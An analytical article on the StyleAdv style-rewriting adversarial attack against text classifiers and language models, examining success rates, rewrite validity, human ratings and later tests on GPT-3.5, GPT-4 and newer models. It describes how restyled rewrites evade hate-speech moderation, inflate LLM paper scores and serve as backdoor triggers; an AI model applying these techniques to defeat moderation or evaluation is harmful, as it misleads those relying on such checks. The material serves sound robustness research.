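The guess is plausible but can't cover every post, since plenty of racism on such forums contains no slurs. Kassem and Saad print several such posts that their attack paraphrased successfully, including one that complains about a "terrible wave of immigrants". Comparing success rates for posts with and without abusive words would test the guess. Separate success rates for each direction would also help, because someone trying to get past moderation needs hateful posts to be classified as clean, and the paper's single rate combines those flips with clean posts classified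 as hateful.

The figures for news need caution for a different reason. The articles are about twice as long as the reviews, so a rewrite has more chances to drop a detail, and an article's topic may depend on that detail. Suppose an article reports that a football club has sold shares. If the rewrite leaves out the shares, "sports" is a reasonable label, but the change from "business" still counts as a successful attack.

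Kassem and Saad's automatic scores suggest that StyleAdv loses more content on news than on reviews. The average similarity between their adversarial rewrites and the originals was 73 to 76 out of 100 on SST-2 reviews but only 53 to 57 on AG's News, depending on the classifier attacked. A second score, which estimates whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, was 50 to 57 for reviews and 39 to 44 for news. Neither score measures whether the subject of a particular article changed.

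### How fluent are the results?

Qi and colleagues also scored the adversarial examples on fluency and grammar. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how badly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts the words of a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so a lower number means more predictable wording. They measured grammar by the number of errors that a grammar checker found. The ranges below cover the three victim classifiers.

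| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | GAN | 752–4,644 | 3.34–9.26 |
| SST-2 | SCPN | 433–553 | 3.20–3.43 |
| SST-2 | StyleAdv | 181–229 | 1.13–1.16 |
| HS | SCPN | 223–653 | 3.37–4.10 |
| HS | StyleAdv | 255–267 | 1.26–1.39 |
| AG's News | SCPN | 262–344 | 4.39–5.26 |
| AG's News | StyleAdv | 233–339 | 2.59–3.14 |

StyleAdv's sentences have fewer grammar errors than those of the other attacks in every case. Their perplexity is also lower in every case except hate speech with BERT as the victim, where StyleAdv scores 263 and SCPN 223. The researchers' statement that StyleAdv beats the other attacks on all measures is therefore slightly too strong.

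The paper doesn't give the same scores for the original texts, so we can't tell from the table how much the rewriting reduces fluency. Each attack's scores also come from different sentences, because only texts whose prediction the attack changed have an adversarial example to score. For SCPN on hate speech, these texts are few and possibly unusual.

StyleAdv no longer had the lower perplexity in the rerun. With BERT as the victim on SST-2, Kassem and Saad measured an average of 1,115 for StyleAdv and 468 for SCPN. They had converted all texts to lower case, removed the punctuation and used a larger version of GPT-2. A few very strange sentences can also raise an average perplexity a great deal. A grammaticality classifier rated about 58% of the reviews from each attack as acceptable. For news, the figures were 52% for StyleAdv and 29% for SCPN.

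### What fifty tries can do

The attack rewrites a review in a different style and succeeds if any one of up to 50 rewrites changes BERT's prediction. Its success rate is 91.47%, but each rewrite could still fail most of the time.

A simple calculation, which Qi and colleagues don't make, shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that every query has the same chance p of producing a flip, independently of all the others. The chance that 50 queries all fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰, so the success rate is

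1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

Setting this to 0.9147 and solving gives p = 1 − 0.0853^(1/50), which is about 0.048. A chance of 4.8% per query is enough. With that value of p, the success rate depends on the query budget like this:

| Queries allowed | Chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 21.8% |
| 10 | 38.9% |
| 25 | 70.8% |
| 50 | 91.5% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

The same formula gives 6.3% per query for DistilBERT on film reviews and 0.7% for DistilBERT on hate speech.

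Real inputs differ from this simple model mainly because some texts are much easier to flip than others. If 91.47% of reviews had a 20% chance of flipping on each query and the rest never flipped, the success rate after 50 queries would still be almost exactly 91.47%, but a single rewrite would succeed 18.3% of the time on average, nearly four times as often as in the simple model. Repetition has a similar effect, because if STRAP produces the same sentence twice, the second query is wasted and the remaining ones must succeed more often to reach the same total.

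Differences between styles have a small effect in the opposite direction. If just one of the five styles could flip the prediction for a given review, only ten of the attack's 50 queries would be useful. Each of those ten would need a 21.8% chance of success, which averages 4.4% over all 50 queries.

The success rate for a single rewrite could therefore be close to 5% or many times higher. The paper reports only the final success rates, and not how many queries the successful attacks took, which would narrow the range.

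The calculation also affects the comparison with SCPN, which uses ten syntactic templates according to Kassem and Saad. If each template gives one rewrite, SCPN has ten chances per text even when the budget allows 50 queries. It isn't clear whether Qi and colleagues ran it that way. If they did, then under the same assumption of independence, SCPN's 52.84% on film reviews would become 97.7% with 50 chances, which is higher than StyleAdv's rate. On hate speech, 6.56% would become 28.8%, still well below StyleAdv's 51.25%. These figures are not predictions, because additional templates might work less well than the first ten, but they make the gap on film reviews hard to interpret.

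### Flips that are not the classifier's mistake

Some of the 50 rewrites may have lost the original meaning, and a changed prediction counts as a success even when the classifier is right to change it. If the rewriting system reversed the sentiment in one of every 21 rewrites, an attack with 50 queries would succeed about 91% of the time against a sentiment classifier that never makes a mistake, the same as the rate against BERT.

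BERT appears to have misclassified the eye-opener review, but human raters judged that only 49.5% of StyleAdv's sampled adversarial reviews had kept the original sentiment.

Rewrites probably lose more meaning when the classifier handles the original text well, because the search takes longer to find one that changes the prediction.

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) measures this loss for a different method, which further trains a paraphrasing model to write paraphrases that change the classifier's prediction. The paper tests the model before and after this training on Financial PhraseBank, a collection of sentences from financial news labelled by sentiment. The model succeeded about eight times as often after the training. In a small check by human readers, all of the original model's adversarial examples had kept their true label, compared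 with 59% of the trained model's.

StyleAdv generates rewrites with STRAP, which isn't trained to change the classifier's prediction, and keeps only the rewrites that change it. This filtering can favor unfaithful rewrites, so the adversarial examples may be much less faithful than STRAP's average output.

### Later tests of the attack

Kassem and Saad ran StyleAdv against BERT and two newer classifier families, RoBERTa (2019) and DeBERTa-v3 (2021). They report each classifier's accuracy on the adversarial sentences, counting a prediction as correct if it matches the original text's label.

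| Victim classifier | Accuracy on StyleAdv's sentences | Accuracy on SCPN's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| BERT-large | 30.0% | 70.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 29.3% | 95.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 28.0% | 82.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 36.8% | 74.8% |

StyleAdv was again much more effective than SCPN. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa did no better against it than the smaller ones, and DeBERTa-v3 did only somewhat better. The weakness therefore extends beyond the three classifiers in the original study, although all these models are of the same general kind.

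Subtracting these figures from 100 doesn't reliably give attack success rates, because Kassem and Saad don't state which of their five datasets the adversarial sentences came from, and some of the errors may be on texts that the classifier already got wrong before the rewrite. BERT-base was wrong on 69.4% of the sentences, while the attack's average success rate against it over the three datasets in the original study was 67.0%.

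Lin and colleagues tested StyleAdv on large language models that score scientific papers. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the model's total score for a paper, summed over aspects such as originality and clarity, by at least one point, rather than if it changed a label. They report success rates of 82% to 92% for StyleAdv, which needed between 25 and 32 queries on average, compared with 43 to 69 for the character-level and word-level attacks they tried.

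A one-point rise in the total is easy to achieve with eight aspects, most of them scored on a scale such as 1 to 10. Attacks that only introduced typos or stray punctuation succeeded 77% to 91% of the time, nearly as often as StyleAdv. If a model's scores vary between runs, a search that keeps the highest of about 30 totals will often find an extra point even when the changes to the text have no effect. Scoring the unaltered paper 30 times and keeping the highest total would show how much of the increase comes from this selection alone.

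## How did human raters judge the rewritten sentences?

Human raters found that about half of StyleAdv's adversarial film reviews kept the original sentiment. Qi and colleagues randomly sampled 200 adversarial SST-2 examples for each of the three attacks. Three annotators from a data annotation company decided whether each example's sentiment matched the original's, and the majority answer counted.

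| Attack | Same sentiment | Sentences out of 200 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAdv | 49.5% | 99 | 43–56% |
| SCPN | 43% | 86 | 36–50% |
| GAN | 3% | 6 | 1–5% |

The paper gives only the percentages. The intervals come from the usual approximation

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed share and n is 200. They allow for chance in which sentences the researchers drew, but not for mistakes by the annotators.

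Qi and colleagues rank StyleAdv first for validity, 6.5 points ahead of SCPN. With samples of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points in SCPN's favour to 16 points in StyleAdv's, so we can't tell from this study which of the two preserves sentiment more often. Both are far better than GAN.

GAN's 3% is so low that it probably reflects how the annotators treated nonsense. If they were asked whether a garbled sentence had the same sentiment as a clear one, they would naturally say no, whereas guessing between positive and negative labels would match the original about half the time. Some of StyleAdv's 101 rejected sentences may also have lost their sentiment without acquiring the opposite one, as happened to "Knoxville aint for me".

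### What the study left out

The study covered only film reviews because of cost, so there are no validity rates for hate speech or news. An attack success rate of 89.54% on news, for example, could include an unknown number of articles whose subject actually changed.

The paper also doesn't report which victim classifier the sampled sentences had fooled, how many were in each style, or how often the three annotators agreed. Agreement can be poor even among annotators who have passed a qualification test. In *HyperStyler*, such annotators judged whether a rewrite matched an author's style, and their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sentiment is easier to judge than an author's style, but a 2–1 vote on a lukewarm review is weak evidence either way.

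Keeping the sentiment is also a much weaker requirement than keeping the meaning. An enthusiastic review of a war film could become an enthusiastic review of a comedy and still pass. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers, calls label preservation "a narrow aspect of total semantic preservation". The weaker requirement is the right one for attacking a sentiment classifier, but the share of rewritten sentences that are faithful paraphrases is probably lower than 49.5%.

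### How many reviews had a valid adversarial example?

To estimate how often an attack really worked, we can multiply its success rate by its validity rate. StyleAdv changed BERT's prediction for 91.47% of the reviews attacked, so

0.9147 × 0.495 ≈ 0.453.

The attack therefore produced a valid adversarial example for about 45% of the reviews (39% to 52%, allowing for sampling error). This assumes that sentences from attacks on BERT were valid as often as the sampled sentences, which may have come from attacks on any of the three classifiers.

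The same calculation gives about 23% for SCPN and 0.8% for GAN. StyleAdv still finds roughly twice as many valid examples as SCPN, almost entirely because it changes more predictions. As noted earlier, it is unclear how many rewrites SCPN was allowed to try, so this comparison is uncertain too.

An attacker who read the rewrites could do better than 45% by rejecting any that changed the classifier's prediction but lost the original sentiment, then continuing the search. This would take more queries.

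### Is half a normal result?

Qi and colleagues describe their validity results as comparable to those of the earlier study whose procedure they followed, *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019). In that study, they tested three attacks that replace single words. They also sampled 200 adversarial SST-2 sentences per attack and had three people judge each, but the raters labelled every sentence "positive" or "negative". Between 65.5% and 74.5% of the adversarial sentences kept their label, depending on the attack and the classifier, compared with 90% of unaltered sentences.

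StyleAdv's 49.5% is 16 points below the worst of these results, a gap that sampling error can't easily explain. Some of the gap may be due to the different question raters answered, since raters who have to choose a label can match the original one by chance even when a sentence has no clear sentiment.

The results closest to StyleAdv's come from a version of one attack in which Zang and colleagues deliberately loosened the limits on word substitutions. Against BERT, its success rate on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but its validity fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. Multiplying the two gives 49% before the change and 47% after, so the extra successful attacks added no valid examples. Against an older kind of network, the product rose from 44% to 54%.

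Their own best word-level attack changed BERT's prediction for 91.2% of SST-2 sentences, almost exactly StyleAdv's rate, with 72% validity. About 66% of its attacks were therefore both successful and valid, compared with 45% for StyleAdv. The comparison favors the word-level attack, which could try many more candidates than StyleAdv's 50, but it shows how much two attacks with the same success rate can differ in validity.

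Other studies of automatic attacks also report higher validity than StyleAdv's. In *TCAB*, raters found that 67.6% of the sampled texts had kept their label, with a range of 61.1% to 73.9% across attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers agreed with the original label for about 72% of altered reviews, and that for five of the nine attacks, readers disagreed with it on more than a quarter of the examples.

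*Adversarial GLUE* (2021) used a much stricter test than the StyleAdv study's majority vote on sentiment. For this benchmark, human annotators filtered the output of many attacks, removing examples that had changed meaning or that were too ambiguous for the annotators to agree on. For most attacks, more than 85% of the examples failed. The benchmark recalculates each attack's success rate using only the examples that passed, and every rate is below 11%.

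### How a search finds the bad rewrites

The raters saw only rewrites that had changed a classifier's prediction. These are an unusual selection, so the 49.5% does not show that STRAP ruins half of the reviews it rewrites.

Let a be the chance that a rewrite changes the sentiment, and b the chance that it keeps the sentiment but fools the classifier anyway. Suppose also that the classifier notices whenever the sentiment has changed. Then

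chance of a flip = a + b, and validity rate = b / (a + b).

In the simple model from the last section, the chance of a flip was about 4.8% per query for BERT. If a and b are each half of that, or 2.4%, the validity rate is 50%, very close to what the raters found. Yet in this example 97.6% of all rewrites keep the original sentiment. Most of these also leave the prediction unchanged, so the attack discards them and the raters never see them.

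The true rates could be quite different, because some reviews are much easier to flip than others. If we use the more uneven distribution considered earlier, where a single rewrite succeeds 18.3% of the time on average, a would be about 9%, and STRAP would still keep the sentiment in about 91% of its rewrites.

The selection effect gets stronger as classifiers improve. In the table below, the share of rewrites that change the sentiment stays at 2.4%, while the classifier makes fewer mistakes on the rest. The attacker has 50 queries, each with the same independent chance of a flip.

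| Rewrites that keep the sentiment but fool the classifier | Attack success rate | Validity rate | Reviews with a valid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 91.5% | 50% | 45.7% |
| 1.2% | 84.0% | 33% | 28.0% |
| 0.6% | 78.2% | 20% | 15.6% |
| 0% | 70.3% | 0% | 0% |

Success rates alone show only a modest improvement from the first row to the last, although the weakness had disappeared.

There is some evidence that when an attack targets a weaker classifier, more of its adversarial sentences keep their original meaning label. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) had three people label each of 100 adversarial film-review sentences produced by their SCPN attack, and 77.1% kept their original label. Qi and colleagues found 43% for the same attack. The 2018 study attacked an older network that was right on only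 83.1% of ordinary test sentences, whereas the classifiers that Qi and colleagues attacked were right on 88% to 92%. A weaker classifier makes more real mistakes for an attack to find, so more of the adversarial sentences should keep their label. The two studies also asked their raters different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, paid crowdworkers and several automatic attacks replaced words in the same 170 film reviews. Separate raters then judged the sentiment of the edited reviews, including those where the classifier's prediction had not changed.

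| Who or what made the edits | Sentiment kept when the prediction changed | Sentiment kept when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 82% | 97% |
| TextFooler | 93% | 100% |

In every row, the edits that changed the prediction were less faithful than those that didn't. (TextFooler's 100% means little, since the attack failed on only one review.) The gap is largest for people, who were told to preserve the meaning but could watch the classifier's confidence fall as they typed. When a person's attempt failed, the researchers used the version that came closest to changing the prediction, and 90% of these versions still kept their sentiment.

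Selection among edits may not be the only cause. When a review expresses a mild opinion, the classifier's label is easier to flip, and small changes are also more likely to make readers misjudge the review.

### How faithful is STRAP without the search?

Qi and colleagues chose STRAP partly because it "would not change the possibly task-relevant attributes of text like sentiment". That claim goes beyond what Krishna and colleagues had tested. They excluded sentiment datasets from their evaluation because changing sentiment, the task in those datasets, is attribute transfer. Although STRAP is not trained to reverse opinions, its training includes nothing specifically meant to preserve them.

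Krishna and colleagues had people judge whether STRAP's outputs were paraphrases of the inputs. For each version of the system, three crowdworkers rated each of 150 sentence pairs. They labeled the output as not a paraphrase, an ungrammatical paraphrase, or a grammatical paraphrase. The table counts both kinds of paraphrase.

| Test data | Most likely word each time | Random drawing with p = 0.9 |
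|---|---|---|
| Formality | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Shakespeare | 79.3% | 54.0% |

The right-hand column is probably more relevant to an attack, because StyleAdv needs random sampling to get a new rewrite from each seed. Qi and colleagues don't report the value of p they used.

The percentages are rough. The raters' agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found modern sentences easier to judge than Shakespeare. The researchers also counted any output that exactly copied its input as a perfect paraphrase without showing it to a rater, which can only have raised the scores.

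Comparing StyleAdv's 49.5% with the 54% or 56.7% doesn't show that the search does little harm, because the raters were answering different questions. "Machine made of straw" fails as a paraphrase of a sentence about straws of carbon, but it doesn't change any opinion. Many rewrites that failed the paraphrase test would presumably pass a sentiment test, so STRAP's ordinary output could keep the sentiment far more often than it keeps the full meaning.

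The missing experiment is a simple one in which raters judge 200 restyled reviews, drawn at random before any are run through the classifier, using the same question as in the validity study. If 95% kept their sentiment, the claim about STRAP would be nearly right for ordinary rewrites, and the search would have caused most of the changes in sentiment. If only 60% did, STRAP itself would have caused many of them.

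A later study, *STEER* (Hallinan, Brahman and colleagues, 2023), compared STRAP with newer rewriting systems but didn't use them to attack a classifier. Three language-processing experts rated 330 rewrites, ten for each of the eleven styles from each of three systems. GPT-3, a language model more than 200 times the size of the one STRAP uses, preserved meaning significantly better than STRAP. The third system, which the researchers built, was only slightly better than STRAP at preserving meaning but much better at reaching the intended style.

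GPT-3 often kept the meaning without properly changing the style. The study combines style, fluency and similarity into a single automatic score out of 100. With ten examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 21.0 for biblical style and 4.9 for romantic poetry, below STRAP's 26.9 and 15.7. On tweets, GPT-3 scored 29.5 and STRAP 8.0. An attacker who replaced STRAP with a model like GPT-3 would probably start with more faithful rewrites, but a search for rewrites that change the classifier's prediction would still favour the unfaithful ones.

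### Natural does not mean faithful

Qi and colleagues also tested whether people could tell that a machine had rewritten a sentence. The test was part of their work on backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants restyled sentences in a classifier's training data so that the style later triggers a chosen label. Annotators saw 160 ordinary film-review sentences and 40 that STRAP had put into biblical style. Three annotators labeled each sentence as human-written or distorted by a machine, and the majority vote decided the result.

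The annotators' F1 score for finding the biblical sentences was 15.09 out of 100. F1 combines two kinds of mistake:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses).

The paper also gives an F1 of 87.03 for recognising ordinary sentences. The two scores fit only if the annotators caught 4 of the 40 machine-written biblical sentences (10%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 160 ordinary human-written ones (5.6%), a difference small enough to be chance. Inattention alone doesn't explain this result, because the annotators easily spotted the sentences from two other backdoor attacks that insert odd words or a fixed phrase, with F1 scores of 85.37 and 83.33.

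This result is good for an attacker who wants to avoid notice, but it is not evidence that the rewrites are valid. The annotators could judge whether a sentence sounded human without seeing the original, but they would have needed the original to judge whether the rewrite was faithful. A fluent rewrite that turned a bad review into a good one would easily pass as human-written.

The results for naturalness and validity differed in the word-level study too. Zang and colleagues had raters score how natural each sentence seemed, from 1 for machine-generated to 3 for human-written. Unaltered sentences averaged 2.30 and the adversarial ones 2.17 to 2.21. This difference wasn't statistically significant for any attack, although it came close for those on BERT. Validity dropped significantly for every attack.

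Qi and colleagues print four sentences alongside their biblical-style rewrites, and say that the rewrites preserve the meaning well. One original sentence, from a review, calls a film "a shameless sham, calculated to cash in on the popularity of its stars". The rewrite calls it "a shameless device, devised to make money by the fame of the stars". This is a fair paraphrase that keeps the contempt, though "device" is an odd word for a film and loses the accusation of fakery.

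In another pair, the original describes a film as "a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth". The rewrite begins "This is a mighty work of the lord" and later mentions "power and truth". It drops "stunning" and "lyrical" and seems to attribute the film to God. A rater asked about meaning should probably reject the rewrite, but one asked about sentiment could reasonably accept it, because it is still high praise.

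## How much of the effect remains without a search, and in large language models?

Large language models still become less accurate when each film review is restyled only once, with no search for a rewrite that fools the model, but the loss is far smaller than one might expect from StyleAdv's success rates of over 90%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023, correctly labelled 94.4% of the original reviews and between 83.1% and 90.6% of the restyled versions. The older GPT-3.5 lost up to 26 percentage points.

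These tests use fixed rewrites, which the rewriting system produces without consulting the victim classifier. The classifier's answer to every rewrite counts, so repeated tries by the attacker can't explain a loss of accuracy. Unlike a search, a fixed test doesn't favour unfaithful rewrites, but it still includes some. Each rewrite keeps the label of its original, so a model that correctly notices a changed sentiment is marked wrong.

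### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *DECODINGTRUST*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested both models on 872 sentences from SST-2. They used STRAP's method to rewrite each sentence in the style of a tweet, Shakespeare, a Bible verse and romantic poetry. They made two versions in each style, one by choosing the most likely word at every step (p = 0) and the other by sampling words with p = 0.6.

They also made two versions that changed only individual words. One added misspellings and extra spaces, and the other substituted Shakespearean words, such as "doth" for "do". The models had to answer "positive" or "negative" without seeing any examples first.

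| Version of the reviews | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.38% | 88.65% |
| Misspellings and extra spaces | 93.81% | 87.39% |
| Shakespearean words | 92.66% | 83.26% |
| Tweets, p = 0 | 90.37% | 82.00% |
| Tweets, p = 0.6 | 90.60% | 80.96% |
| Poetry, p = 0 | 86.01% | 68.58% |
| Poetry, p = 0.6 | 85.78% | 69.27% |
| Shakespeare, p = 0 | 89.11% | 80.05% |
| Shakespeare, p = 0.6 | 83.14% | 64.56% |
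| Bible, p = 0 | 84.52% | 70.99% |
| Bible, p = 0.6 | 83.14% | 63.07% |

Random drawing made Shakespeare much harder for both models but made almost no difference for poetry.

These accuracies give only a range for the attack success rate, which counts only texts that the classifier originally got right. GPT-4 classified 823 of the original sentences correctly, and 725 of the biblical ones at p = 0.6. So at least 98 of the 823 flipped from right to wrong, and at most 147 did, because GPT-4 made only 147 errors on the biblical sentences. A single biblical rewrite therefore flips between 12% and 18% of the sentences that GPT-4 had classified correctly. For GPT-3.5 the range is 29% to 42%.

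An attacker who could try several fixed rewrites of each review might succeed much more often than with just one, even against a model that classifies most individual rewrites correctly. Each review has eight whole-sentence rewrites, and GPT-4 misclassifies an average of 13.4% of them. If its errors were independent, it would misclassify at least one of the eight for 69% of the reviews. Its errors probably cluster on difficult reviews, which would make the true figure lower, but it can't be below 16.9%, the error rate on the hardest single version.

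GPT-4's answers also give some indication of how often STRAP changes a review's sentiment when no search selects the output. GPT-4 gave the original label to 83% to 91% of these ordinary rewrites, whereas human raters judged that only 49.5% of StyleAdv's adversarial reviews had kept their sentiment. This suggests that the search caused much of the loss of sentiment in StyleAdv's examples. GPT-4 is no substitute for human raters, though, partly because it had to choose a label even for rewrites with no clear sentiment. If it guessed on those and was right about half the time, an error rate of 10% could mean that 20% of the rewrites had lost their sentiment.

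### Newer models on the same sentences

*AIXAMINE* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) tested models available in April 2025 on the same rewrites. The table also includes the 2023 results for GPT-4. For the four whole-sentence styles, it uses the versions with p = 0.6, and the last row averages all ten altered versions.

| Version of the reviews | GPT-4 (2023) | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek Chat | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Grok 3 |
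|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and extra spaces | 93.8% | 92.9% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 94.5% |
| Shakespearean words | 92.7% | 90.1% | 90.3% | 91.3% | 93.6% |
| Tweets | 90.6% | 89.6% | 88.7% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Poetry | 85.8% | 85.8% | 83.6% | 87.4% | 86.9% |
| Shakespeare | 83.1% | 82.3% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Bible | 83.1% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 83.6% | 83.5% |
| Average of all ten versions | 87.9% | 87.0% | 86.2% | 88.6% | 88.9% |

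(The paper's text puts Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o above 90% overall, but its own table gives 88.62% and 86.95%.)

GPT-4 was a large improvement on GPT-3.5, which averaged 75.0% on the ten versions, but two years later the best of these four models was only one point better than GPT-4. Meaning lost in the rewriting would explain this small gain well. If the rewriting had removed or reversed the sentiment of, say, a tenth of the sentences, even a perfect model could recover their original labels only by luck. But a weakness shared by all the models would produce the same pattern.

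Deniz and colleagues don't give the models' accuracy on the original sentences, so the comparison can't show how much accuracy each model lost through restyling. The two studies may also have worded their instructions differently. The developers of all four newer models have since released successors, which might do better.

The paper's results for smaller models are harder to use. R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a larger one, scored 14.07% overall. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer, and its low scores are little evidence about the effect of style. All ten of its scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 91, apparently because the paper tested it on only 91 sentences per version instead of 872.

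The errors on restyled reviews have three main explanations. The rewriting may have changed the meaning, the wording may be unlike the model's training data, or the model may use style as evidence for a label. More than one can apply to the same sentence.

### Changed meaning

Deniz and colleagues print every version of one positive review. The original calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The table shows what happened to this phrase in the other versions.

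| Style | p = 0 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | "a refreshingly serious look at young women" | "a refreshingly serious look at young women" |
| Poetry | "the film's young ladies' view" | "the film's cheeky view of female life" |
| Shakespeare | "a most refreshingly serious look at young women" | "a soberly sad look on young women" |
| Tweets | "a refreshingly serious look at young women" | "a refreshing look at teenage girls" |

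Five of the eight versions clearly keep the praise. The first poetry version gives no verdict, and "cheeky" in the second could be praise or criticism. "Soberly sad" might describe a good film or a bad one. A model that labeled any of these three negative would count as wrong, although a reader might well agree. One example isn't enough to estimate how common such rewrites are, but it shows that some of the models' errors may not be real mistakes.

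The ranking of the styles gives some indirect evidence. When Krishna and colleagues tested STRAP with p at 0.6, its biblical output was the least similar to its input, followed by Shakespeare, poetry and tweets. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and all four newer models rises in the same order, from biblical reviews to tweets. GPT-4's accuracy does too, except that it is the same on the Bible and Shakespeare.

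That is what we would expect if lost meaning caused the errors. But there are only four styles, and the similarity scores come from different input sentences. The models also all classified the same reviews, so the six similar rankings are not independent evidence. Similarity scores can also be too low for faithful rewrites that use unusual words. If that happened here, unfamiliar wording could explain the ranking just as well.

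### Unfamiliar wording

Wang and colleagues expected the models to handle tweets better than the other styles because the web is full of tweets, which makes them less likely to be out-of-distribution, meaning substantially different from the data a model learned from. Both models did do best on tweets. But STRAP's tweets are also the most similar to their originals, so this result doesn't show whether the models did better because tweets were familiar or because their meaning was better preserved.

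Unfamiliar spelling can cause models to make errors even when a person could easily understand the text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, added typos to the questions of a multiple-choice knowledge test but left the numbers unchanged. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. The effect seems to depend on the task, since misspellings lowered GPT-4's score on film reviews by only 0.6 points.

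The same researchers tested whether style alone makes a text look unusual inside a language model. They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, on nothing but simple stories written by GPT-4. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Write x for the model's activity at one point in a text, x̂ for the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and zᵢ for the strength of feature i. Their "energy score" is

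F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ), summed over all features,

where s is the median reconstruction error on the training text and pᵢ is how often feature i is active there. The score is high when the autoencoder describes the activity badly, or when features that are normally rare become strongly active.

The average score was 527.9 for the training stories, 558.0 for fairly modern poems and 600.4 for Shakespeare. Both kinds of verse therefore registered as unusual, and Shakespeare did so more strongly, although the scores for different texts overlapped.

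This supports the idea that style can be unfamiliar to a model, but the model tested had not been trained on verse of this kind. GPT-4 and Grok 3 were presumably trained on a great deal of Shakespeare. In a similar test with typos, the scores of normal and altered text overlapped more in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to its broader training. The style experiment also used genuine literature instead of STRAP's rewrites and did not involve classification, so it doesn't show whether text with high scores is more likely to be mislabeled.

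One better test of unfamiliarity in the film-review results is the version with Shakespearean words, which has archaic vocabulary but mostly keeps the original sentence. GPT-4 lost only 1.7 points on it, compared with 11.2 on the whole-sentence Shakespeare version at p = 0.6. GPT-3.5 lost 5.4 and 24.1 points. Archaic words alone therefore seem to explain a small part of the loss. Unusual sentence structure could explain more. The word substitutions also aren't perfectly faithful, as when "young women" became "young distaff" in one review.

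The other test gave the models eight labelled examples before each question. The examples were either ordinary reviews or reviews in the same style as the test sentence. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with three sets of examples, and the table shows the average accuracy on the versions with p = 0.6.

| Model | Style of the test reviews | No examples | Ordinary examples | Examples in the same style |
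|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Shakespeare | 64.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Bible | 63.1% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Poetry | 69.3% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4 | Shakespeare | 83.1% | 86.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4 | Bible | 83.1% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4 | Poetry | 85.8% | 88.0% | 89.2% |

The sentences being classified are the same in every column, so the examples can't have restored any lost meaning. In all three styles, GPT-3.5 scored more than six points higher with examples in the matching style than with ordinary ones. Some of its errors must therefore have been avoidable. They probably occurred because the style was unfamiliar or because the model wrongly treated it as a sign of sentiment.

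GPT-4 gained only about one point when the examples matched the reviews' biblical style. Ordinary examples raised its accuracy on the original reviews from 94.4% to 95.9%, so even with biblical examples it remained 11.2 points worse on biblical reviews, the same gap as with no examples. That fits the view that many of GPT-4's remaining errors come from damaged sentences, although eight examples may be too few to correct a tendency the model learned from a huge amount of text.

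### Style as a cue

A style cue is a stylistic feature that a classifier uses as evidence for a label. If solemn language appeared mostly in favourable reviews during training, a classifier might be more likely to predict "positive" for any review containing "hath". Restyling a review could then change the prediction without changing the opinion or making the text harder for the model to process.

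For this to happen, the classifier must at least be able to detect the style. When Qi and colleagues trained BERT to do so, it was right 94.69% of the time for the biblical style but only 78.43% for the tweet style. BERT may have partly detected traces that STRAP leaves in all its output. Those traces should also be in the tweet-style text, so much of BERT's extra accuracy on the biblical text probably comes from the style itself.

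This experiment, called a probe, shows that BERT can learn to recognise the styles when trained to. It doesn't show that BERT uses them when classifying sentiment, because the probe would give the same result for a sentiment classifier that ignored style.

*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) comes closer to showing such reliance. Katyal trained one classifier to recognise automated Twitter accounts (bots) from 12 simple features of an account's profile description and a sample tweet, such as their length and the number of links and hashtags. He then edited the bots' tweets to match the statistics of human tweets by limiting the number of links, hashtags and mentions of other users, putting long runs of capitals into normal case, and removing repeated exclamation and question marks.

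Katyal made these edits without using the classifier, so they were also fixed rewrites. They lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen bot as more bot-like than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of such pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 15.8% to 21.5%.

Changed meaning can't explain the errors in this test, because an account run by a program is a bot whatever its tweets say. Unfamiliar wording is also an unlikely cause, since the edits made the tweets more like the human tweets in the training data. The classifier relied on surface features that a bot's operator could change.

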